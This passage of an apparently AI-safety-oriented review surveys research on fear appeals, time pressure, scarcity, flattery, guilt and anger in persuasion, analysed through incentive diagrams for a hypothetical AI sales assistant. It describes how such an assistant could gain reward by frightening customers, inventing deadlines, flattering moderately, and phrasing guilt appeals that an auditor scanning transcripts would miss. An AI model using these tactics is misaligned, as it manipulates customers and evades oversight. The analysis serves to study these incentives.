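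The replication's failures matter more for the sales assistant than its successes, because a burglary is a negative event and buying a subscription is a choice rather than an estimate. However, the replication measured only how prone people were to each emotion and left out the study that induced emotions. The best evidence that a frightening message raises estimates of a specific danger is therefore still the 2003 experiment, in which the researchers provoked the emotions and the danger was real.

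### An experiment on misleading advertisements

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested arousal on something close to a purchase. In all, 116 adults aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 completed the experiment. Each played one of three versions of a reaction-time game for money, which the researchers had partly rigged:

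- In the version meant to excite them, players lost a fairly large sum early in each round and then gradually won money, to the sound of clapping or a cash register.
- In the version meant to anger them, they won a large sum early and then gradually lost money, to booing or a buzzer.
- In the low-arousal version, they won or lost little or nothing, and there were no sounds.

After each of eight rounds, players rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt. They then looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement for a product such as a diet pill, luggage or a fuel-saving device. The US Federal Trade Commission had designated each advertisement as misleading. Players rated, on seven-point scales, how much they believed one of its claims and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost did not matter.

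The game did not work on everyone. To decide who had responded, Kircanski and colleagues combined each player's ratings of arousal $A$ and valence $V$, measured from the middle of the scale:

$$\text{positive arousal} = \frac{A + V}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{negative arousal} = \frac{A - V}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Players of the exciting version counted as responders if their positive arousal rose by at least 0.5 in the first half of the game. Players of the angering version needed the same rise in negative arousal. Players of the low-arousal version counted as responders if their average arousal rose by less than 0.5. This left 71 older and 68 younger adults for the main analysis.

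Compared with the low-arousal group, intention to buy was 0.49 points higher in the excited group (p = 0.021) and 0.50 points higher in the angered group (p = 0.019). But belief in the advertisements was only 0.07 points higher in the excited group and 0.23 points higher in the angered group, and neither difference was significant.

An early brief on the experiment, *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, reported that arousal raised intention to buy in older adults but not in younger ones. It covered only the first four rounds. The published analysis covers all eight and tests the age difference directly. It found no significant difference (p = 0.766 for excitement and 0.498 for anger). Its estimates imply that excitement raised intention to buy by 0.55 points in older adults and 0.43 in younger ones, and that anger raised it by 0.63 and 0.35. So the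 experiment gives no good reason to think that younger adults are immune, although with 20 to 26 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate age difference.

Selecting responders is a more serious weakness. Random assignment makes the three groups comparable, but they may no longer be comparable once researchers drop people according to how they reacted. Kircanski and colleagues found no differences between responders and the rest before the game, but they could check only what they had measured. The effects were weaker with everyone included. The formula can also count a player as a responder when she is no more aroused than before. If her valence rating fell by one point while her arousal stayed the same, her negative arousal score would rise by 0.71. Nobody spent any money, so the result concerns intentions.

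### Whether one arousal variable is enough

A pleasant and an unpleasant state had almost the same effect in the experiment, which fits both a single arousal variable and Lerner and Keltner's theory. The experiment compared excitement with something close to anger, and Lerner and Keltner had already found that angry people judge risk much as happy people do. Testing fear would have separated the two views, but none of the three games was designed to cause it. Kircanski and colleagues did not ask which emotions the players felt, and they suggest that repeated losses may have made players angry and so more willing to take risks.

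Loewenstein's theory also requires more than one variable. His formula has a separate intensity for each visceral factor, because hunger makes food attractive and fear makes safety attractive. The experiment fits that part of his theory badly, because winning or losing a rigged game made people more willing to buy luggage or diet pills, which have no obvious connection with the game. Some of the effect of arousal may therefore extend beyond goods that would relieve the feeling.

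Arousal ratings alone also only partly accounted for players' intention to buy. A larger rise in arousal and a larger fall in valence each predicted a greater intention to buy among players of the angering game, but neither change predicted it among players of the exciting game.

A diagram with only an arousal variable could mislead an analyst. Suppose one message tells customers that a burglar is still at large nearby, and another that the police caught him and let him go. Both might raise arousal equally, but if the first mostly frightens people and the second mostly angers them, their estimates of the risk of burglary may move in opposite directions. An analyst who averaged over both messages could then conclude that arousal has no effect on these estimates. This is another reason to record the kind of emotion as well as its intensity.

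### Arousal as a mediator and as a moderator

If an alarming message arouses a customer and the arousal makes her buy, arousal is a mediator. The fraud experiment tests only the second step, because the game, not the advertisements, caused the arousal. The results support an effect of arousal on purchasing, and suggest that this effect does not work through credibility, since credibility hardly changed.

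Arousal may also be a *moderator*, a variable that changes how strongly one thing affects another. A calm customer buys if she believes the offer, but arousal may lead her to focus on the promised reward and overlook signs of deception, so that her doubts no longer stop her. Kircanski and colleagues cite a study of phishing in which people who attended to an email's visceral triggers put less effort into reading it, noticed fewer signs of deception and were more likely to reply.

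A simple formula allows for both roles. Let $C$ be how far the customer believes the offer and $A$ how aroused she is, each from 0 to 1. Her chance of buying is

$$P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 A - \beta_3 A C.$$

One extra unit of belief raises the chance of purchase by $\beta_1 - \beta_3 A$, so a positive $\beta_3$ means that arousal weakens the link between belief and purchase. With invented values of 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 for the four coefficients, 5 in 100 calm customers who disbelieve the offer buy, compared with 25 in 100 who believe it. High arousal raises the figure for disbelievers to 15 in 100 but leaves the figure for believers at 25.

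An assistant with a poor offer would then gain more from alarming people than one with a good offer would. It would also gain less from being believed when customers are aroused: 10 extra sales per hundred customers, compared with 20 when they are calm.

Kircanski and colleagues looked for this weakening in an exploratory analysis. They compared the link between credibility and intention to buy across the three arousal groups and the two age groups, and found no significant differences (all p-values above 0.076). The weakening is therefore a hypothesis, and a sample of 139 is small for testing it.

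The graph is the same whether or not arousal weakens the link between credibility and purchase. In both cases, credibility and arousal each have an arrow to purchase, and any interaction between them is part of the function that determines purchase. The path test therefore gives the same result, even though the size of the incentive differs. If arousal does weaken the link, the assistant gains most from causing alarm when its plain message fails to convince.

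## Fear and urgency

The fraud experiment used a game to arouse people, but a sales assistant has to frighten them with its message. A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. The burglary message is one, and health campaigns use them against smoking and skin cancer.

### From threat to action

Frightened people sometimes protect themselves and sometimes avoid thinking about the danger. The *extended parallel process model* is meant to explain both reactions. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes it as two judgments, one after the other.

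The customer first judges how much harm a burglary would do and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. Otherwise, she judges whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether she could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). If the message doesn't mention either, she relies on past experience and existing beliefs.

If she believes she can cope, she deals with the danger, perhaps by buying the subscription. Witte calls this *danger control*. If she feels threatened but helpless, she deals with her fear instead, and may refuse to think about burglary, deny the risk or dismiss the message as manipulative. This is *fear control*, and it makes her less likely to protect herself.

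In 1988, US officials urged most households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded because they thought their own risk was low. By contrast, people near two French nuclear power stations felt threatened after the Chernobyl accident. In a poll, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

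In Witte's model, the perceived threat determines how strongly someone responds, and her belief about coping determines which way. Let $T$ be the threat she perceives and $C$ her perceived ability to cope, both from 0 to 1. A simple formula that fits this description is

$$R = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } T < C \\ -T & \text{if } T > C \end{cases}$$

where a positive $R$ means protective action and a negative $R$ means avoidance. Witte calls the switch between them the *critical point*. If $C$ is 0.6, raising the threat from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the customer keener to buy, but at 0.7 she closes the page. An assistant could therefore gain by alarming her up to that point. It could also praise the subscription, which raises $C$ and leaves room to alarm her further.

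In this model, protective action comes from the two beliefs, whereas intense fear leads to avoidance. If that is right, the assistant sells most when customers believe in the danger without feeling very frightened. Loewenstein's theory suggests instead that fear can increase sales, because people may buy to relieve it. The two theories therefore disagree about whether the arrow from fear to purchase represents a positive or negative effect.

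### Fear with and without a remedy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by a modest average of $d = 0.29$, where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person who saw a frightening message would outscore a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

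Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, left out attitudes and found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons. Their new search added only 15 comparisons to those they took from the earlier database, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one. Only six studies met the much stricter criteria of *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), which required experiments to vary threat and efficacy in every combination and to measure behavior.

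All three analyses compared fear appeals that offered a convincing remedy with fear appeals that did not:

| Analysis | Outcomes | Effect with a remedy | Effect without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions, behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| *Threatening communication* | Behaviour | 0.31 | None detected |

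The definition of a remedy differs between the rows. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any statement that the action works or that the reader can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two, and the table gives their result for statements that the action works. Statements that the reader can do it made no difference (0.29 with them, 0.31 without). For the sales assistant, this suggests that frightened customers respond more to "the alarm stops burglars" than to "you can sign up in two minutes". But the evidence for this is weak, because only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's data varied the two kinds of statement independently.

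The analyses differ on whether fear works at all without a remedy. One reason may be that the two larger ones include many studies of attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Another is that people may already know a remedy the message leaves out, as someone reading about a burglary already knows that locks exist.

A frightening message that tells people they will struggle to cope may have a different effect from one that doesn't mention coping. In a small experiment by Smalec and Klingle, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, frightening messages about bulimia urged readers to seek help. Fear increased help-seeking when the message said this would be easy ($d = 1.40$) and reduced it when the message said this would be difficult ($d = -0.60$). Witte's model predicts this reversal, but each figure comes from only 22 people. Across 17 comparisons in Bigsby and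 Albarracín's data, messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect of 0.23. Without a workable remedy, then, fear usually becomes less persuasive rather than counterproductive.

Tannenbaum and colleagues go further and conclude that no known circumstances make fear appeals backfire. Their conclusion is about averages over groups of studies. Some individual samples showed negative effects, including one of 52 smokers with an effect of −1.57, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

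They also tested whether persuasion falls after the critical point, as predicted. In the 21 samples that used at least three levels of frightening content, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (a difference of −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Extra fear therefore seems to add little, although the interval is wide enough to include a modest gain or loss. An average could also miss the critical point if confident readers became more willing to act while helpless ones gave up.

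Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a single action, such as a vaccination, as when they recommended a repeated one, such as exercise (0.43 against 0.21). This result is more worrying for the use of fear in sales, because starting a subscription is a single action, even if the payments continue for years.

Fear may still not change what people do outside an experiment. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals had generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

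### The missing measurement of fear

Most of this research measured the effect of frightening messages rather than the effect of fear itself. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis included a measure of how frightened people felt. In those samples, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) also found that road-safety messages greatly increased fear (a correlation of 0.64).

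These results support the claim that the messages cause fear, but not that the fear causes action. Researchers typically used the fear ratings only to check that a message was frightening enough. The average effect of 0.29 therefore combines any effect through fear with any effect through beliefs about the threat, and these data can't separate the two. The average effect also can't settle the disagreement between Loewenstein's theory and Witte's.

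A stronger warning may not even change beliefs much. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022), people who read a more threatening article scored only slightly higher on perceived threat (16.86 against 16.53). Their intentions to follow the measures were no stronger.

### Deadlines and deliberation

A deadline can change a choice without frightening anyone. A customer with ten seconds to accept an offer can't compare prices, even if she is calm.

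In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* (2015), 40 people made risky choices about money under low or high time pressure. High pressure cut the average decision time from 4.6 seconds to 2.7. Under low pressure, people took longer over choices about losses than choices about gains. This difference disappeared under high pressure, so the deadline removed the extra time they would have spent on possible losses.

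Pressure can also make wording more influential. A *framing effect* occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. They tend to avoid risk with gains and accept it with losses. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), time pressure strengthened both tendencies. Eye-tracking showed that people under pressure looked at less of the available information and, in the later stages, tended to look at information that matched the frame.

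If this applies to sales, a deadline is a tactic in its own right and also strengthens the effect of wording, so an assistant can gain more by choosing its words carefully when customers have less time. The effect is not universal, though, and *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (2023) describes earlier findings on time pressure and decisions as mixed.

Having less time to think would lead people to choose faster and search less. But a countdown may also make them tense, which could produce some of the same behaviour. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a countdown to people who have ample time. If they still chose differently from people without a countdown, lack of time could not be the reason.

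### Scarcity messages

Shops more often set deadlines of hours or days, which leave plenty of time to think. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 effects from 131 studies of messages saying that a product or offer was limited. These messages raised intentions to buy by 0.31 standard deviations. Time limits alone raised them by 0.34, but that estimate comes from only 27 effects and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.53.

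The effect of a time limit also depended on the product. It was almost zero for practical products (0.02) and larger for products that people buy for pleasure (0.32). It was 0.63 for purchases that buyers care a lot about and 0.20 for those they care less about. A home-security subscription is practical but also matters a lot to the buyer, so we can't predict from these averages how well a deadline would sell it. Some of these averages are based on fewer than ten effects.

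*A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) covers 335 effects from 37 articles, with a similar overall effect of 0.28. The effect was 0.40 for time limits and 0.29 for quantity limits, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ladeira and colleagues found a much larger effect when high demand made a product scarce than when the seller restricted supply, but Barton and colleagues found no significant difference, and their estimate for restricted supply was slightly higher.

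Scarcity could increase sales in several ways, and only some involve emotion. A buyer may want to avoid regretting a missed offer. She may also take scarcity as a sign of quality, and scarcity raised perceived quality by 0.47 in Barton and colleagues' analysis. A message that changes her beliefs about the product can increase sales without arousing emotion.

Researchers also disagree about how arousal caused by scarcity affects thinking. Ladeira and colleagues describe one view that excitement makes people rely on instinct, and another that it focuses their attention on relevant information and makes them think more carefully. Average effects on purchasing can't show which view is right, because people may buy more in either case.

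### Scams that combine threat and deadline

In a common email scam, the sender tells the reader that a thief has broken into her bank account and that she has 24 hours to confirm her password through a link. The threat frightens her, and the link offers a remedy that takes one click. Fear appeals tend to work best when the remedy seems effective and requires only one action. The deadline discourages her from phoning the bank, which would expose the scam. Sellers may also insist on immediate action because they know strong feelings subside.

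*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019), a field experiment on phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money), describes a similar mechanism. Words that suggest threat or vulnerability push the reader to act at once and distract her from signs that the email is fake.

To test this directly, researchers could send people emails that differ only in whether they contain a threat or a deadline, then compare the click rates. *Creative Persuasion* (2018) provides less direct evidence. Participants wrote their own phishing emails, and the analysis related the strategies they used to how recipients responded. Recipients were more likely to respond immediately to emails that:

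- looked like notifications
- used an authoritative tone
- appeared to come from a friend
- expressed a shared interest
- told them that something had failed

Emails that offered deals or had a positive tone did worse. Deadlines did not predict success either way.

That result counts against the idea that any deadline makes a scam more effective, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a deadline. The writers chose their own strategies, so emails with deadlines may have differed from the others in many ways. Messages about failure succeeded, which is consistent with an effect of fear, but friendly messages also succeeded, so phishing can work without fear.

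*Many phish in the 𝒞* (2022) gives a reason to think that careful calculation can't fully explain how people respond to phishing emails. A perfectly rational reader would weigh the benefits of opening genuine emails and rejecting fake ones, and the harm from either mistake. The attacker can do little to change these, yet success rates vary with features of the email that don't affect them. Emotion is only one possible reason, because the model also allows for routine, as when an employee opens a fake invoice because it looks like the ones she handles every day.

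Knowing that urgency is a warning sign may not help people much. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) asked 214 younger and older adults to judge 24 emails, half of them scams. Some participants then learned the common features of scams, including urgency, and everyone judged 24 new emails. The lesson made people more likely to call any email a scam, but no better at telling scams from genuine emails.

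### Arrows for threat, coping, fear and time

The sales diagram already has nodes for the customer's estimate of the risk and for her alarm. It also needs to represent whether she thinks she can cope and how much time she thinks she has. The four variables are her *threat belief* (how likely and how serious she thinks a burglary is), her *coping belief*, her *fear* and the *time available*. The evidence suggests these paths:

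- wording → threat belief → purchase
- wording → threat belief → fear → purchase
- wording → coping belief → purchase
- wording → coping belief → fear → purchase
- wording → time available → purchase
- wording → time available → fear → purchase

The model also needs arrows from time available to both the threat belief and the coping belief, because a customer with a free evening can look up local crime figures or ask a neighbour about locks. The coping belief has its own effect on purchases and also changes the effect of the threat belief, so the function for purchases must let the two interact. A greater threat may make a sale more likely if the customer trusts the subscription, but less likely if the customer thinks nothing will help.

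The diagram has an arrow from threat belief to fear, but Lerner and Keltner's work also supports an arrow from fear back to threat belief, since frightened people see more risk. The two arrows would form a loop. The analyst can avoid this by splitting threat belief into two nodes, one for what the customer thinks when she first reads the message and one for what she thinks once she is frightened.

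All four variables lie on a path from the wording to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each. Removing the incentive to frighten customers would leave the incentive to rush them. The assistant could describe the risk accurately and calmly, and still gain reward by inventing a deadline.

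## Flattery, guilt and anger

A sales assistant can also sell without frightening or rushing anyone. It might try to flatter a customer by saying she obviously plans ahead, make her feel guilty by reminding her that her elderly father is alone in the house on weekdays, or make her angry by complaining that the courts keep letting burglars go. Angry people are usually agitated, but a customer can feel flattered or guilty while staying calm.

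### Why flattery works

People tend to like whoever praises them. They also have a reason to believe the praise, because it supports their good opinion of themselves. Praise may also lower their scrutiny, since people who are told they are right have little reason to look for mistakes.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether a computer could flatter people. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. Those who received insincere praise knew it did not depend on their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and rated the computer more highly than those who received generic feedback. They responded much like those who received sincere praise.

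The experiment was small and is now old. It belongs to a line of research based on the theory that people treat computers as if they were human. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, disputes that theory for the kind of machine Fogg and Nass used.

Chan and Sengupta found in 2010 that flattery can work even on people who recognise it as a sales tactic. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they showed people a new department store's advertisement, which praised the reader's sense of style. Most readers saw the ulterior motive and took it into account in their considered opinion of the store, but their quick, automatic reaction was more favourable. That reaction also better predicted how likely they said they were to shop there or join the store's club. HKUST, the researchers' university, reports that one of the studies involved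 55 students, who answered questions about the store again three days later. The store was fictional, so the results concern intentions rather than purchases.

In another experiment, some people first wrote about a trait they wanted to change, and others wrote about a trait they valued. Flattery had more effect on the automatic reactions of those who had criticised themselves, which suggests that it works partly by restoring self-regard. A sales assistant could exploit this by asking a customer what she regrets about her past efforts to protect her home, then praising her for taking its protection seriously now.

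### Experiments on sycophantic AI

Researchers call an AI system *sycophantic* if it excessively agrees with, flatters or validates its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on how sycophancy affects people's view of their own conduct. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, but participants did not know about this verdict. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

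The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Trusted the adviser's ability | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
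| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

People who had read sycophantic replies were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of them did so, compared with three quarters of those who had read disapproving replies.

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. In that experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The imagined disputes are better evidence that sycophancy misleads people, if the online community judged them fairly.

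Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies may work by keeping people's attention on themselves. These replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In the experiment that varied the stated source, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Telling participants that an AI system had written the reply made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

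#### What the replies were compared with

All of these results compare approval with disapproval, so they don't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from criticism, or what people would have thought without any advice. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, while one group received no advice. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Contrary to what 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected, the gap between people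 leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, which suggests that the advice did not make them more extreme.

A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument. It narrowed the gap less than the ordinary chatbot did, but did not widen it compared with no advice. Both research teams found that more sycophantic chatbots leave people closer to their original view than less sycophantic ones do. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the gap shrank because even a flattering adviser supplies useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

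The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A quarrel with a friend often reflects on whether someone is a good person, but choosing an investment has little bearing on that. If flattery works by protecting self-regard, it should have more influence in the quarrel task. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of task to the same people.

#### Whether people want more flattery

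Cheng and colleagues conclude that because people like sycophancy, developers have little reason to reduce it. But people may want only a certain amount. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and weaker evidence suggested they were also less willing to use it again.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this view. Participants talked to an unmodified chatbot or to one with an objective persona or one of two sycophantic personas. The objective chatbot scored lower than the unmodified one on respect, satisfaction and trust (an average of 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust). But the unmodified chatbot did not differ significantly from either sycophantic one on any of the three measures.

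These results suggest that a system gains by moving from criticism to ordinary agreeableness, but gains little or even loses by going further. If so, a chatbot trained to bring users back has an instrumental control incentive on how flattered they feel, but its best policy is moderate flattery, which users may not notice.

#### Lower scrutiny

A chatbot can also lower people's scrutiny without praising them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot that confirmed their guesses, contradicted them or behaved as usual. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this study as evidence that using AI may strengthen *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes.

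*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices problem-solving tasks and quizzed them before and after they used a chatbot. A less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The analysis covered 576 pairs of answers, with many from each participant. An agreeable assistant can therefore do harm by leaving a mistake uncorrected, and the user may never discover the mistake.

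### How much of this is emotion

In their 804-person experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to repair the conflict, and replies that endorsed their behaviour affected both even when the tone was neutral. If flattery worked by exciting people, the warm replies should have had more effect.

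*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive eagerness to please) and excitement. People rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the two kinds differed far more in agreement (d = 2.17) and obsequiousness (d = 1.85) than in excitement (d = 0.46). These ratings measure the chatbot's manner, not the user's arousal, but they show that a chatbot can be very sycophantic without sounding excited.

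Some of the effect may not be emotional. A person who asks whether she treated her sister badly, and hears that she did not, has received evidence. If she trusts the adviser, she should become more confident even if the answer gives her no pleasure. The experiments on sycophantic AI do not separate this effect from that of feeling flattered. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust in an AI system, so the first effect can occur without the second. The diagram therefore needs one path through what the customer believes about herself and another through how pleased she feels.

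Flattery can backfire when people notice the praise is indiscriminate. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users wrote that its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, and some users valued the support. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the discussions can't show how many users never notice it.

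### Guilt and the urge to repair

People feel guilty when they notice that their behaviour falls short of their own moral or social standards. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, distinguish guilt, which concerns something a person did or failed to do, from shame, which concerns lasting features such as her character. Because she may still be able to put right what she did, guilt creates an urge to apologise, compensate the victim or cooperate. A *guilt appeal* is a message that provokes guilt and, usually, suggests an action that would relieve it. The assistant makes a guilt appeal when it reminds the customer about her father and then offers the subscription.

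The customer can feel guilty without having done anything wrong. Survivors of disasters and layoffs often do, as do some people who benefit from inequality they did not cause. This gives an AI system more sources of guilt to use, because almost anyone has a relative they could do more for. A companion chatbot could also make a user feel guilty just for ending a conversation.

Guilt can also last for hours without much physical arousal. A customer may think about her father on and off all afternoon, feel a little worse each time and buy the subscription that evening, though a heart-rate monitor might show nothing unusual.

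#### Guilty people and guilt appeals

People who feel guilty are more likely to do what someone asks. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 effects and found a correlation of 0.26 between guilt and compliance, or 0.35 after correcting for flaws in measurement. Peng and colleagues object that much of this research studies people who have just done something wrong, and who may comply for reasons other than guilt, such as wanting to repair their reputation.

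Messages designed to provoke guilt have a smaller effect. Peng and colleagues combined 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 0.54 on that scale, almost three times as much. The messages increased guilt by 0.46 standard deviations, but intentions by only 0.29 and behaviour by only 0.16.

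Estimates vary widely by use. In health, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* found a correlation of 0.49 across eight studies. Peng and colleagues found no effect on health outcomes (−0.01), but from only two studies, and they argue that the other analysis included messages that were not meant to provoke guilt. For advertising and marketing, the use closest to the sales assistant, they found a slightly negative effect (−0.11), also from two studies. So there is no good evidence that guilt sells products, but two studies are too few to rule it out.

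#### Blame and resentment

Peng and colleagues found that guilt appeals had a larger average effect when they only described someone's suffering (0.36) than when they blamed the reader (0.08). The difference was only marginally significant once they accounted for other features of the messages. They also cite O'Keefe's earlier analysis of five studies, in which more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive (a correlation of −0.26).

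Resentment is a likely reason. Turner and Rains found that more intense guilt appeals made people feel guiltier (a correlation of 0.29), but also angrier (0.24, from eight studies). People who think an accusation is unfair, or that the sender is using their conscience against them, may become angry at the sender.

Turner and Rains also tested whether messages that produced more guilt were more persuasive, and found neither a linear relationship nor one that rises and then falls. This is only modest evidence against guilt as the mediator, because the studies also differed in topic, audience and wording. Accounting for anger, which might have cancelled the benefit of guilt, did not change the result in the eight studies that had measured it.

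Guilt appeals seem to work better when they offer a way to make amends. In Peng and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.22 when messages recommended one and −0.20 when they did not. But only three studies left the recommendation out, and the difference was not significant after controlling for other features. A direct request can also make people feel coerced. In experiments by Graton and Ric, guilty people paid more attention to subtle cues about making amends and viewed them more favourably.

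An assistant that learned from sales might therefore avoid reproaching anyone. It could mention that older people find burglaries especially distressing, describe the subscription's panic button and leave the customer to think of her father. She would find this harder to recognise as a guilt appeal, and so would an auditor who searches transcripts for accusations.

### Anger, blame and confidence

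As Lerner and Keltner's theory implies, angry people carry their certainty and their readiness to blame into unrelated situations. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) describes an experiment in which anger from films, readings or memories made people trust their co-workers less, although the co-workers had not caused it. Anger also makes a person blame the other person more, which in turn makes her angrier.

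Angry people's optimism is mainly about themselves. In research that Lerner and Tiedens review, angry people gave higher odds than sad people did to angering events, such as a dealer knowingly selling someone a faulty car. But other studies found that angry people were optimistic about their own future. They rated themselves less likely than average to divorce or have heart trouble, although people prone to anger face a higher risk of both. Lerner and Tiedens conclude that angry people expect bad things to happen but think they will prevail.

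This makes anger an awkward tool for selling protection. A customer who is angry about local crime may expect more burglaries in the district and still think she could stop any burglar. Anger should work better if the assistant presents the cameras as a way to catch the culprits. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) suggests that anger may affect how people see risk especially strongly when the risk involves redressing a wrong or deterring another. If anger does make people more willing to take risks, it could also help sell risky products such as speculative investments.

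#### Does anger make people careless?

Lerner and Tiedens review several experiments in which angry people thought less carefully than sad people or those in a neutral mood, relying more on stereotypes and paying less attention to the quality of arguments. One explanation is that anger makes people feel certain, so they see no need to check.

Other experiments found the opposite. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which angry people were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones than people in a neutral mood. In another, people angry about domestic terrorism read a related policy story more carefully than people afraid of terrorism.

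The intensity of the anger may explain the conflict. Walter and colleagues grouped experiments by how angry they had made people. At lower levels of anger, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones (anger's correlation with attitudes was 0.10 for strong arguments and −0.04 for weak ones). At higher levels, argument strength made no significant difference (−0.01 and 0.06). If this is right, a persuader with a good case would do best to make people only slightly annoyed, and having a bad case would matter less when people are very angry. But the comparison rests on only 11 experiments.

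Across all 55 studies and 6,805 people, provoking anger had no significant effect on attitudes (−0.03) or intentions (0.06). It had a small effect on behaviour (0.15), but 11 of the 13 studies that measured behaviour were about negotiation, which is unlike reading a sales message. Unpublished studies found weaker effects than published ones, so these averages may be too high.

#### Who the anger is aimed at

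The averages combine different kinds of anger. Walter and colleagues found that anger from an unrelated source made people's attitudes slightly less favourable to a message (−0.09), while anger caused by the message's subject had no significant effect (0.03). Anger worked better when the message included a claim that the recommended action would be effective (0.07, compared with −0.08 without one). This resembles the finding that fear appeals need a convincing remedy.

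A persuader can use anger at a third party because it gives people a reason to act and someone to act against. The assistant can direct the customer's anger at burglars or lenient courts and present the subscription as a way to fight back. Anger at the assistant, or at the shop that runs it, usually makes her less likely to buy, because it gives her a reason to distrust the offer and refusing is an easy way to punish the seller.

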